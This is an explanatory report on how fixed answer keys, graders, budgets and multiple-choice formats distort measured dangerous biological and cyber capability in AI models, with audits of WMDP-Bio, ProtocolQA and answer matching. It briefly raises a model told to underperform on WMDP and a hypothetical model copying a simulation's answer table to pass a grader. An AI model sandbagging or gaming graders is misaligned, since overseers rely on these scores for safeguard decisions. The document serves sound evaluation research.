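# How fixed answer keys and constrained test formats distort measured dangerous capability in AI models

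## What does automatic grading require of a dangerous-capability test?

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as troubleshooting work with viruses or breaking into a computer network. AI developers and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run these tests on new models, usually before release. The results affect how strong a developer makes the model's safeguards. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, a model rates as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat, and as "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI treats Astra as High, and concluded that it was not Critical because it scored below the threshold on all four tests for that level. This is an inability argument, which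 uses low scores to conclude that a model lacks an ability and so can have lighter safeguards. Whether the argument holds depends on what the scores measure.

Developers can look for a dangerous ability by having specialists probe a model by hand, which is called red teaming. They can also run an uplift trial, in which people attempt a task with the model's help and researchers estimate how much it helped. Both methods are slow, and their results are hard to compare. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, note that only benchmarks, by which they mean closed-ended questions with automatic grading, allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies. But automatic grading requires something to check answers against, and someone has to prepare it before the model answers.

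### The four parts of a graded task

An automatically graded task consists of a question, a response format, a grader and a budget.

The question is everything the model receives, including the scenario, any images or files, and the instructions. For ProtocolQA, a biology question set from the research organisation FutureHouse, the writers planted glaring errors in published laboratory protocols and described the failed results. The model has to say how to fix each procedure.

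The response format is the form an answer must take. In multiple choice the model picks from listed options, and in free response it writes its own answer. Some formats fall in between, such as a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio that OpenAI runs. Each scenario in that test comes with four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Longer tasks may call for a file, a working program or a ranked list of predictions.

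The grader marks the response by comparing it with an answer key, which can be a stored answer, a unit test (a small program that checks whether other code works), a secret string or a rubric. Secret strings are common in cyber testing, where a capture-the-flag task requires the model to recover one, called the flag, by hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes tasks in which the model must break into vulnerable software on a virtual machine to read the flag. The grader then only has to check whether the string the model submits matches the flag.

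The budget covers time, tools, attempts and tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 16 times on each scenario in its cyber range, a simulated network for multi-step attacks, and recorded a pass if at least one run succeeded. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an RNA design challenge with a tighter budget, in which the model had one million tokens and two hours of tool use. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026; "CB" means chemical and biological), estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources and warned that the limit may hide ability.

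### One question in three versions

Suppose a student grows baker's yeast in sugar broth and measures the broth's cloudiness every hour with a photometer, which shines light through a small sample. The readings climb for six hours and then go flat, although the broth still looks thicker each time. What should the student change? The stored answer is to dilute the sample before measuring, because a very dense sample blocks nearly all the light and further growth hardly changes the reading.

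In the first version, the model answers with the letter of one of four options: dilute the sample, heat the broth to 80 °C, double the sugar, or take the reading with the lamp off. It can get the answer by recognising the right fix or by ruling out the other three, and a random guess still has a one in four chance of being correct. The grader compares letters and almost never misreads one.

Without the options, the model must think of the cause on its own, and grading becomes much harder. "Mix one part culture with nine parts water first" has to count as dilution, so the developer can't just compare strings and needs a human reader or a second AI model working from a rubric. A worse problem is that the question has another good answer. Yeast cells sink, so a sample that has stood for a few minutes can read too low, and swirling it just before the measurement may be what the student needs.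 A key that lists only "dilute" gives that answer no credit. The multiple-choice version avoided this problem because swirling was not an option. Free response also lets a model hedge. A reply that lists eight possible fixes, with dilution sixth, might pass a lenient rubric, even though a student who tried them in order would waste an afternoon.

The third version is a task with tools. The model operates a simulated photometer and pipette, can run code, and has to submit a corrected growth curve. A program compares the curve with the true cell counts in the simulation and passes anything within 10%. The model can now dilute or swirl, as long as the method works, and its phrasing no longer matters. But it also has to plan a series of measurements, recover from a botched one, do the arithmetic and save the file in the right units, and a correct diagnosis in a badly formatted file scores zero.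 If the limit is 20 readings, a model that could have finished in 30 fails. And since the program checks only the finished curve, a model that found and copied the simulation's own table of cell counts would pass without measuring anything.

All three could appear in a system card as "yeast troubleshooting", and there is no reason to expect the same number from them.

### The measurement equation

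The yeast task shows two kinds of grading error. In a false rejection, the grader marks a valid answer wrong, as with the swirling answer. In a false acceptance, the grader marks a result right although the model did not show the ability being tested, as with the copied table. Both errors can occur in one test. Anthropic automatically scores a task in which models design DNA fragments meant to slip past the screening at gene-synthesis companies. It warns that the scoring of some criteria may exclude valid approaches and may also pass designs that would not yield a working virus. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

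A short equation keeps track of the two errors:

s = a·p + b·(1 − p)

Here s is the observed score and p is the share of tasks that the model can do. The grader accepts a share a of the model's valid answers and credits a share b of its failures. A perfect grader has a = 1 and b = 0, and then s equals p. False rejections pull a below 1 and lower the score; false acceptances push b above 0 and raise it. With invented numbers for three models, one weak, one middling and one strong:

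| Grader | Score if p = 10% | Score if p = 60% | Score if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors (a = 1, b = 0) | 10% | 60% | 90% |
| Rejects a fifth of valid answers (a = 0.8, b = 0) | 8% | 48% | 72% |
| Credits a quarter of failures (a = 1, b = 0.25) | 32.5% | 70% | 92.5% |
| Both errors (a = 0.8, b = 0.25) | 30.5% | 58% | 74.5% |

In the bottom row, the middling model's score of 58% is almost exactly right, even though the grader misjudged 22 tasks in every 100. It rejected 12 valid answers and credited 10 failures, so the errors nearly canceled out. They would not do so for a much stronger or weaker model. This grader's scores are too high for any model that can do less than about 56% of the tasks and too low for any model above that. As a result, the measured gap between the strong and weak models is 44 points, when the true gap is 80.

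More generally, a model's expected score is at least b and at most a, whatever the model can do. OpenAI found an upper limit of this sort in SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. The public grader could not reliably trace a model's demonstration back to the flaw in question, so OpenAI added an AI agent to audit each attempt.

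Anyone who knows a and b can correct the score using p = (s − b)/(a − b), as long as a is larger than b. The usual correction for guessing on multiple-choice exams is the special case where a is 1 and b is the rate of lucky guesses. For written answers and long tasks, the only way to estimate a and b is to check a decent sample of both the grader's passes and its fails by hand.

Comparing a model with people does not remove this problem. Many tests come with an expert baseline, the score of human specialists on the same questions under the same grading. A flawed grader affects both scores equally if a and b are the same for the model and the specialists. But if the model tends to reach valid answers by routes that the answer key's writers did not think of, while the specialists had training similar to those writers', then a is lower for the model and the comparison makes it look weaker than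 it is.

The quantity p is the share of tasks that the model can do under the conditions of the test, so it depends on the budget, the tools, the instructions and the model's willingness to answer. Astra scored 63.33% on OpenAI's set of 60 four-option questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that seldom reaches print. Many of the misses were refusals, in which the model declined to answer or gave a deliberately incomplete reply. Counting every refusal as a success raises the score to 90%, which is an upper bound because the model would presumably have got some of those questions wrong. The expert baseline is 80%, so whether Astra scores above it depends on how 16 refusals are graded. Instructions also affected accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice set about hazardous knowledge, where it fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when OpenAI told the model to underperform.

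OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on potential capability, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. This holds for p but not necessarily for the observed score s, because enough false acceptances can raise s above what the model could achieve under any conditions.

### How common are fixed answers?

Ho and Berg counted how many of the leading developers' biological tests in mid-2025 consisted of automatically graded, closed-ended questions. The share was four of ten (40%) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, two of four (50%) for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and four of five (80%) for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These percentages rest on few tests and depend on how the tests are counted. Ho and Berg treated four parts of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, as a single test, and counting them separately would raise Anthropic's share to 54%. Their count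 also excludes automatically graded tests with open-ended answers. OpenAI had one such test, so three of its four tests were automatically graded.

The mix has shifted since then. For Astra, OpenAI relied on eight biology tests of its own, not counting two that it was retiring. Two of the eight, SecureBio's 322 virology questions and the 60 questions on tacit knowledge, list answer options. Another two call for short written answers. One is again ProtocolQA, whose 108 questions OpenAI rewrote from multiple choice because it considers the open version harder and more realistic. The other has 156 questions about protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The remaining four, the tests for the Critical level, require numerical predictions, which OpenAI scores against laboratory measurements, most of them unpublished. Only the two tests with listed options would clearly count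 under Ho and Berg's definition, although all eight depend on an answer that existed before the model started.

Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. Its biology section for Mythos 5.1 has five automated tests. Four have the model design or predict something, and only SecureBio's virology test uses listed statements. Cyber testing depends even more on automatic checks. OpenAI retired its older capture-the-flag set once models scored so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguished between them. It now uses six automated tests alongside expert assessments.

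Developers still rely on people for the hardest judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination* found that Anthropic's case that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare weapons expertise depended mostly on human-run exercises, possibly with fewer than ten experts. Three of them judged the chemistry. Two rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. Anthropic also used human graders for the newer Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its account of an exercise in which they scored reports by teams working with the model. No report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and he complains that Anthropic does not say what score would have triggered the higher rating. Human graders are not bound by a rigid answer key, but they have their own a and b, and three graders are too few to estimate either.

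### Measuring the right thing

Even with a perfect grader, p may not be the quantity people wanted to know. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score reflects the ability that people take it to measure. It is lower when something else affects the score, such as skill at eliminating answer options, or when the tasks leave out an important part of the ability.

Ho and Berg doubt that the errors planted in ProtocolQA resemble the mistakes people make in real laboratories, and they add that a would-be attacker could look up the correct published protocol. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, also distinguishes spotting a planted error from helping a person whose experiment has failed. The two abilities may overlap, but a score on the first is only indirect evidence about the second. The multiple-choice format creates a separate problem, which Batalis illustrates by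 asking readers to name the capital of Laos from memory, then offering them London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane. Someone who has never heard of Vientiane can still answer the second question by knowing where the other three cities are.

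## How much can a model score on multiple choice without the knowledge being tested?

Blind guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions like the one about Laos right, but on real tests a model can score much higher without the knowledge being tested. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) audited WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of hazardous biology knowledge. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on it, and three models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. Some of the models' score probably does reflect knowledge, because working out an answer from the options alone can take a fair amount of biology.

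### The correction for guessing

The standard remedy assumes that a test-taker does one of two things on each question: know the answer, or pick at random from all m options. A model that knows a share p of the answers gets those right, plus one in m of the rest:

s = p + (1 − p)/m

Moving 1/m to the left gives s − 1/m = p(1 − 1/m), and so

p = (s − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

This is the measurement equation with a = 1 and b = 1/m. On a four-option test, it turns a score of 25% into 0 and 62.5% into 50%. Examiners often write it as a count. Frary (1988), in the teaching guide *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, takes the number of right answers and subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by m − 1. Someone who guesses on all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

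If nobody leaves a question blank, the correction for guessing lowers scores and widens the gaps between them but cannot change the order of the test-takers. A developer can therefore safely skip it when only comparing models. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment for an open model called CWM, gives raw WMDP-Bio scores of 78.1% for CWM and 83.2% to 86.4% for three other open models, and concludes that CWM is no more capable than its peers. After correction, CWM scores 71% and the best of the others 82%, so CWM is still last. The correction matters more when estimating how much a model knows. On the same benchmark's chemistry questions, it lowers CWM's score from 64.6% to 53%.

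The weak point is the assumption that a test-taker either knows or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". Take the multiple-choice version of the yeast question. A student who has no idea why the readings went flat may still know that heating the broth to 80 °C would kill the yeast and that a photometer needs its lamp. Two options remain, so the student gets half of such questions right, and the correction turns that 50% into 33%. In general, a test-taker who can rule out j wrong options on every question, and guesses among the others, gets a corrected score of

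j/((m − j)(m − 1))

On a four-option test corrected for guessing, a test-taker who guesses after ruling out one wrong option can expect to score 11%. The expected score rises to 33% after ruling out two and 100% after ruling out all three. Frary works through the first case with 15 questions. A test-taker who knows none of the answers can expect to get 5 right and 10 wrong, which leaves 1⅔ points after subtracting a third of a point for each wrong answer.

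The 1⅔ points may be fair credit for partial knowledge, but they don't estimate how many answers the person could have supplied unprompted, which is why Frary calls the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer. The formula can also subtract too much, because it assumes one lucky right answer for every three wrong ones, while a model with a firm false belief picks the wrong option every time.

### What the options give away

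A model needs the question, or at least some idea of what it is about, to eliminate options. But researchers have found that models do well even without the question. They measure this as choices-only accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly from the options alone.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave four open models the answer options from three general benchmarks without the questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer letter, in one case by 33 percentage points. Memorization of the tests does not seem to explain this. Scores stayed close to the baseline when the models saw the question with four identical copies of the right answer, or with four blanks, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. The models' judgments of each option on its own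 did not fully explain the result either, which suggests that they were comparing the options with each other. For example, one even number stands out among three odd ones.

Besides spotting the odd one out, a model that sees only the answer choices can use knowledge of the subject. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read 180 choices-only attempts by three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one attempt, the model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In others, the models recalled relevant facts or ruled out options that were false regardless of the question, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass. In many, they tried to guess the missing question and then answer it. When this led to the correct answer, the guessed question matched the real one 83% of the time on a set of school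 science questions and 77% of the time on MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. When it didn't, the figures were 9% and 13%. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so the researchers treat it as soft evidence. Still, a model that reconstructs a science question from four possible answers and then gets it right is doing more than picking the option that looks different.

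The amount of signal in the options can differ from the amount a given model uses. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to find right answers from the options alone, then tested it on options it had not seen. The last column shows their results after the correction for guessing.

| Test | Options per question | Choices-only accuracy after training | Corrected for guessing |
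|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU that adds six wrong options to each question, which cuts the rate of lucky guesses from 25% to 10%. That should make scores more accurate, but a language model wrote the added options, and as a group they were easier to tell apart from the right answers. The same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers prompted it without the special training, so a model without that training may miss much of what sets the wrong options apart.

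Stronger models seem to use more of the information in the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models across 15 benchmarks. With the question hidden, even the weakest model trained to reason before answering beat the best of the others. After correction for the number of options, the reasoning models also gained more from MMLU-Pro's ten options than the other models did from MMLU's four. So b in the measurement equation depends on the model as well as the test. It can rise from one generation of models to the next, and part of an apparent gain in knowledge may come from better use of clues in the options.

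### The audit of WMDP-Bio

According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), academics and technical consultants wrote the questions for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) to test knowledge that precedes, is adjacent to or is a component of hazardous knowledge, without including the hazardous knowledge itself. The current version has 1,273 biology, 1,987 cyber and 408 chemistry questions (*ICCU*, 2026). Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may not be able to combine what it knows.

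Early signs suggested that the biology scores reflected more than knowledge. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested a small Google model on each question in all 24 possible orders of its four options. The model's ordinary score was 44.0%, or 25% after correcting for guessing, but it answered only 172 questions (13.5%) correctly in every order. This test may be too strict, since a model that knows an answer can still get it wrong in one of the 24 orders because it favours a certain letter. But reordering doesn't change the wording of the options, so a model that always picked the longest option would still pass on every question where that option was correct.

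The cyber questions have similar cues. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes attempts to remove cyber knowledge from a model and then attacks meant to bring it back. The right answer was the longest option on 11 of the 21 questions where an attack raised accuracy, and on 1 of the other 7. With 28 questions, this is only weak evidence that some of the "recovered knowledge" was a recovered habit of picking the most detailed answer.

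O'Brien and colleagues needed a cleaner measure because they were testing whether removing texts about dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps the model ignorant of the subject. They gave three models only the answer options for all 1,273 questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends three months before the benchmark came out, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

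All three models were right on 405 questions (31.81%). Three independent blind guessers would all be right on about 20, and three independent test-takers with the same scores as these models would all be right on about 180. The models were therefore largely relying on the same thing to answer the same questions, whatever it was.

O'Brien and colleagues labelled the 405 questions as open to shortcuts and kept the other 868 as a "robust" subset. From the counts, the three models' choices-only accuracy on those 868 works out to 34%, 29% and 27%, close to chance. These low scores are weaker evidence than they seem that few cues remain, because removing every question that all three models got right was bound to lower their scores on the rest, even if they had only guessed luckily. Testing a fourth model that wasn't used in the selection would give a fairer estimate.

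### Did the removed questions test biology?

O'Brien and colleagues then compared 6.9-billion-parameter models that they had trained themselves. They trained one on unfiltered text and another on text put through a strong filter, which removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect biology vocabulary. They gave these models the questions as well as the options.

| Questions | Unfiltered model | Strong filter | Fall in points | Unfiltered, corrected | Strong filter, corrected |
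|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 12.9 | 37% | 20% |
| The 405 removed | 73.33% | 49.14% | 24.2 | 64% | 32% |
| The 868 kept | 43.20% | 34.68% | 8.5 | 24% | 13% |

(The strong filter's results on the two groups imply 39.28% overall, slightly below the published 39.91%.)

The unfiltered model scored 30 points higher on the removed questions than on the others, and O'Brien and colleagues take the gap as confirmation that the benchmark contains many exploitable patterns. But taking biology texts out of the training data lowered accuracy on the removed questions by 24 points, almost three times the drop on the rest. Removing those texts should have made little difference if the model were only exploiting patterns, since a model can find the longest option without having read about viruses. This suggests that the removed questions also draw on biology knowledge, though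 that is an inference from the table, not a finding that O'Brien and colleagues report.

One of their examples of a shortcut question shows how both could be true. It asks what a certain enzyme does when an influenza virus copies itself. The right answer is the longest of the four, so the crude rule works. It is also the only option that mentions a genome in several segments of "negative-sense" RNA, a textbook description of influenza. Anyone who recognises that description can guess the question and confirm the answer, so a model that sees only the choices could get this item right by using either answer length or knowledge of influenza.

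Another possible explanation for the 24-point fall is that the filter removed so many exam-style texts that the model became worse at multiple choice in general. O'Brien and colleagues tested this, using a slightly weaker filter, by giving the filtered and unfiltered models extra training on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice items. Scores on the 868 questions rose by about two points in both cases, so unfamiliarity with the format explains very little of the fall. Scores may also have fallen further on the removed questions simply because the unfiltered model started higher on them. The corrected scores partly support this, since the strong filter roughly halved them in both groups, from 64% to 32% on the removed questions and from 24% to 13% on the others. By this measure, the removed questions depend on biology texts about as much as the others do. The weaker filter, however, cut the corrected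 score by a third on the removed questions and by half on the rest.

The strongly filtered model still scored 49% on the removed questions, nearly double the score expected from blind guessing. Either some biology survived the filter or the cues alone raise the score that much. The second explanation fits better with the filtered models' chance-level scores on a fill-in version of the test. If it is right, the filtered model gives a better estimate of b than 25% does, because it has similar skills but lacks the knowledge. With b = 49.14% and a = 1, the measurement equation implies that the unfiltered model answered 48% of the removed questions from knowledge. With b = 34.68%, the figure for the rest is 13%. Together these make 24% of the whole test, compared with 37% under the ordinary correction and a raw score of 53%. These figures are rough, and they are too low if the filtered model did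 retain some biology. But on this estimate, more than half of the questions that the unfiltered model answered from knowledge were among the 405 that the robust subset leaves out.

So the robust subset is useful for comparisons that cues might otherwise obscure, such as between filtered and unfiltered models. It is poorly suited to estimating a model's total biology knowledge, because it leaves out many questions that the model could answer from knowledge. A developer that quoted only the lower subset score would correct for the cues but understate what the model knows.

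### When the model can see the question

A model that can answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it is given. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this on models that are now well out of date. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share two options but have opposite answers. The answer to one might be "the sun" and to the other "the rain". A model that uses only the options can't tell the two questions apart, so it can do no better than chance across the pairs.

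Balepur and Rudinger found 820 such questions and ran 12 open models on them, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral. A model that owed its good results on the original benchmarks to cues in the options should have dropped down the ranking, but none dropped far. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical, was 0.88 or 0.91, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. They concluded that none of the 12 was a "choices-only cheater".

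This is good evidence against simply subtracting choices-only accuracy from a model's score, but weaker evidence about the score itself. If all 12 models relied on cues to a similar degree, their order would hardly change, but every score would be too high. That matters because someone arguing that a model lacks dangerous knowledge needs to know how much it knows, not just how it ranks against other models. The questions were also about everyday common sense, and the result predates the reasoning models that Raman and colleagues found to be much better at using options.

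### Telling shortcuts from inference

A more recent tool, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), tries to separate choices-only successes that rely on shortcuts from those in which the model inferred the question. Three strong models answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. Another model judges whether each guess means the same as the real question. The tool flags a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. In the paper's example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which would be a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and pick the can for that reason.

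On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, choices-only accuracy was 83%, but the tool flagged only 6% of the items as having shortcuts. Removing the flagged items from 12 general benchmarks left the ranking of ten models unchanged, and the models averaged 77% on both flagged and unflagged items. By contrast, the gap was 30 points on WMDP-Bio, where O'Brien and colleagues had removed items for choices-only success of any kind. Some of that gap may exist because questions that a model can reconstruct from their options tend to be easy.

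The judge's sorting matched human labels on only 82% of 271 items. More seriously, the criterion can fail in both directions. If a model uses real knowledge to rule out three options but then guesses the wrong question, the tool still flags the item. And a model that saw the item in training can recall the question instead of inferring it, which the tool would count as legitimate. This is a concern for TruthfulQA, since the same audit found 47% of its items online. WMDP was not among the 12 benchmarks. Running the tool on the 405 removed questions would be an easy way to find out how many of them truly allow shortcuts, provided that the models used had not trained on WMDP, which has been public since 2024.

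## How do scores change when the answer options are removed?

Scores usually fall when the answer options are removed, for several possible reasons. The model loses any clues in the options, which can help it partly pass a test without seeing the question, and it can no longer guess among a few candidates. It also has to produce an answer instead of recognising one, which can be harder. Someone then has to decide whether that answer is correct, and scores can fall if the grader marks correct answers wrong.

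### Which ability would misuse require?

To help someone whose cell culture has died for no obvious reason, a model has to come up with the cause without a list of options, as in the free-response version of the yeast question. Choosing among candidates matters when something else has already supplied them. For example, design software may produce hundreds of protein variants when a laboratory can test only ten, and a model that was good only at choosing among them would be valuable there.

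In practice, the ability to choose a good answer overlaps with the ability to write one. Someone could copy a list of likely causes from a textbook and ask the model to choose. A model can also create its own options by drafting twenty answers and keeping the best. So a model that writes poor answers but does well with options isn't necessarily harmless. Still, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) names laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, as a main bottleneck for novices, and tests with written answers match that threat more closely.

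### Answer matching

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The tester gives the model the question without its options and collects a written answer. A second model, the matcher, then reads the question, the written answer and the option the key marks as correct, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. Matching is easier than grading without a key, because a grader without a key has to know the subject.

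To compare grading methods, they measured how often each agreed with a trusted verdict on the same question, using Scott's π. This statistic discounts agreement that would arise by luck:

π = (A − E)/(1 − E)

Here A is the share of questions on which two graders agree. E is the agreement expected by chance, q² + (1 − q)², where q is the average share of answers that the two graders pass. If both pass half the answers and they agree on 90%, E is 50% and π is 0.8.

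The cleanest results come from MATH, a set of math problems, because a program can check written answers by rule. Chandak and colleagues tested a small model on the benchmark's hardest level.

| Grading method | Scott's π against the rule-based check |
|---|---|
| Answer matching, large matcher (DeepSeek v3) | 0.98 |
| Answer matching, small matcher (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek v3 judging without the key | 0.72 |
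| Multiple choice, each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option that the model rates as the likeliest text | 0.07 |

Ordinary multiple choice did badly mostly because it overestimated the model: 85% of its errors were on problems it marked correct but the model got wrong when it had to write its own answer. Judging each option separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But at those pass rates, a π of 0.43 means that more than a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, and the average was close only because wrong passes and wrong fails mostly canceled out.

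People graded the written answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, because no program can check answers in ordinary language. Recent models that compared answers with the key agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other, and even a four-billion-parameter model came close. Models that judged without the key did worse. More than 80% of the errors by the two strongest judges were wrong answers marked correct.

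Removing the options also changed the ranking of models. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and WizardLM 2 dropped. Chandak and colleagues suggest this is because the models that rose had been tuned for chat. Losing the chance to guess can't fully explain the score changes, because correcting for guessing never changes the order of the models.

Losing the chance to guess doesn't explain the full drop either. GPQA-Diamond scores fell by more than 20%, to 60% for the best models, so those models must have scored at least 75% with the options. A model that knows 60% of the answers would reach only 70% by guessing blindly among four options on the rest. Some of the remaining drop probably occurs because models use the options to check their answers. Chandak and colleagues noticed that models given options usually work out an answer first, and if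 it isn't listed, they try again or go through the options one by one. This lets them catch mistakes that, in a laboratory, they would discover through a failed experiment.

The near-human agreement is limited in three ways. The human graders also compared each answer with the key, so both they and the matcher would mark a valid answer wrong if it was missing from the key. The graders kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer, which removed more than half of the questions. The researchers did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by being vague or listing several answers.

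### ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI made a similar change to a dangerous-capability test when it rewrote ProtocolQA as short-answer questions. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the new version, setting a baseline of 54%. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 and the other models it tested all scored below this baseline. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported the same in May for a faster model.

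The exact scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, and from July's GPT-5.6 card. The table also shows TroubleshootingBench, whose questions were open-ended from the start. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. For each protocol, they wrote three questions in which someone makes an error and gets a bad result. Twelve other PhD scientists took the test to provide the baseline.

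| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 37.3% | 36.7% | 36.4% | 43.5% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 44.1% | 49.6% | 53.3% | 48.0% | 36.4% |

The open version of ProtocolQA is very likely harder than the multiple-choice version, but these four system cards can't show how much the rewrite lowered scores because none of them gives the same model's score on both versions.

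TroubleshootingBench is supposed to be more demanding than ProtocolQA, since its protocols are not available online. The expert baseline is much lower on TroubleshootingBench, yet every model in the table scored higher on it. One possible reason is that the ProtocolQA questions originally had answer options, which showed what kind of fix the writer had in mind. Without them, a question may have several good answers and a key that lists only one. That would lower the scientists' scores too, though not necessarily as much as the models'. Another possibility is that the scientists were more familiar with the published protocols in ProtocolQA than with other people's private ones.

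The meaning of the 54% is also unclear. OpenAI called it a "consensus expert baseline" in April but the 80th-percentile expert score in July. If 54% is the 80th percentile of 19 people, only about four of them reached it, and a model at 43.5% could match or outperform a typical PhD scientist. A score below the baseline would then be weak evidence that the model couldn't help a novice.

Small differences in the table mean little, because with 108 questions the standard error of a score near 43.5% is almost five points. OpenAI wrote in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench was lower than GPT-5.5's score, although in June it had reported 44.1% for GPT-5.5. Either GPT-5.5 scored several points higher when OpenAI retested it, or the comparison was with GPT-5.5 Pro.

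### Fifty-three options

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, is the best source for directly comparing results with and without answer options on the same biosecurity questions. The researchers wrote 61 questions about which software to use for a biological task. Thirty-two only described a function, such as generating protein structures, while the other 29 placed the choice in a scenario with some potential for harm. Seven models with access to web search answered every question three times in each format.

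In multiple choice, the models chose from a list of 53 program names without descriptions. In free response, they had to name a program themselves. On the questions without a scenario, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list, and all seven scored only marginally lower without it. On the scenario questions, scores were lower in both formats and again generally higher with the list.

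So removing the options lowered these models' scores only slightly, at least on the simpler questions. Two features of the design probably helped keep the gap small. The first is the length of the list. A blind guess among 53 programs succeeds about 2% of the time if one is correct and 9% if five are. Ruling out a few bad options barely improves those odds, and bare names offer few clues to a model that doesn't recognise them. A list of four would probably have raised the multiple-choice scores and widened the gap.

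The grading also differed between the formats. In multiple choice, a model could earn credit only for programs on the answer key. In free response, Lee and colleagues also accepted other programs that their biologists considered suitable and specific enough. This more generous grading offset some of the difficulty of producing an answer without a list. Scoring the written answers against the key alone would widen the gap between the formats, but part of the increase would come from wrongly rejecting suitable programs. The more generous rule is probably the better measure of what a user would gain, since a suitable program is just as useful if the test's writers didn't think of it.

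Apart from making guessing possible, the list still helped by narrowing the search. Its 53 programs came from an index that had identified more than 1,100, and the questions were built around those the index rated as state of the art. A model with web search could look up the listed names one by one, whereas in free response it first had to find them. But web search also made free response easier, so the gap may not be as small for models working from memory.

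With 32 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about seven points, so a small gap for any one model could be noise. All seven models did better with the list, which is stronger evidence, though weaker than seven separate experiments because the models all answered the same questions. The drop on the scenario questions is harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues wrote those questions separately instead of adding context to the other 32, so the scenario questions may just be more difficult.

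### The fill-in version of WMDP-Bio

O'Brien and colleagues removed the options from WMDP-Bio differently, without having the model write an answer. For each question, they calculated how likely the model was to continue it with each of the four options, adjusting for length, and counted the likeliest option as the model's answer. Random guessing would therefore still score 25%, but the model can't compare the options or rule any out.

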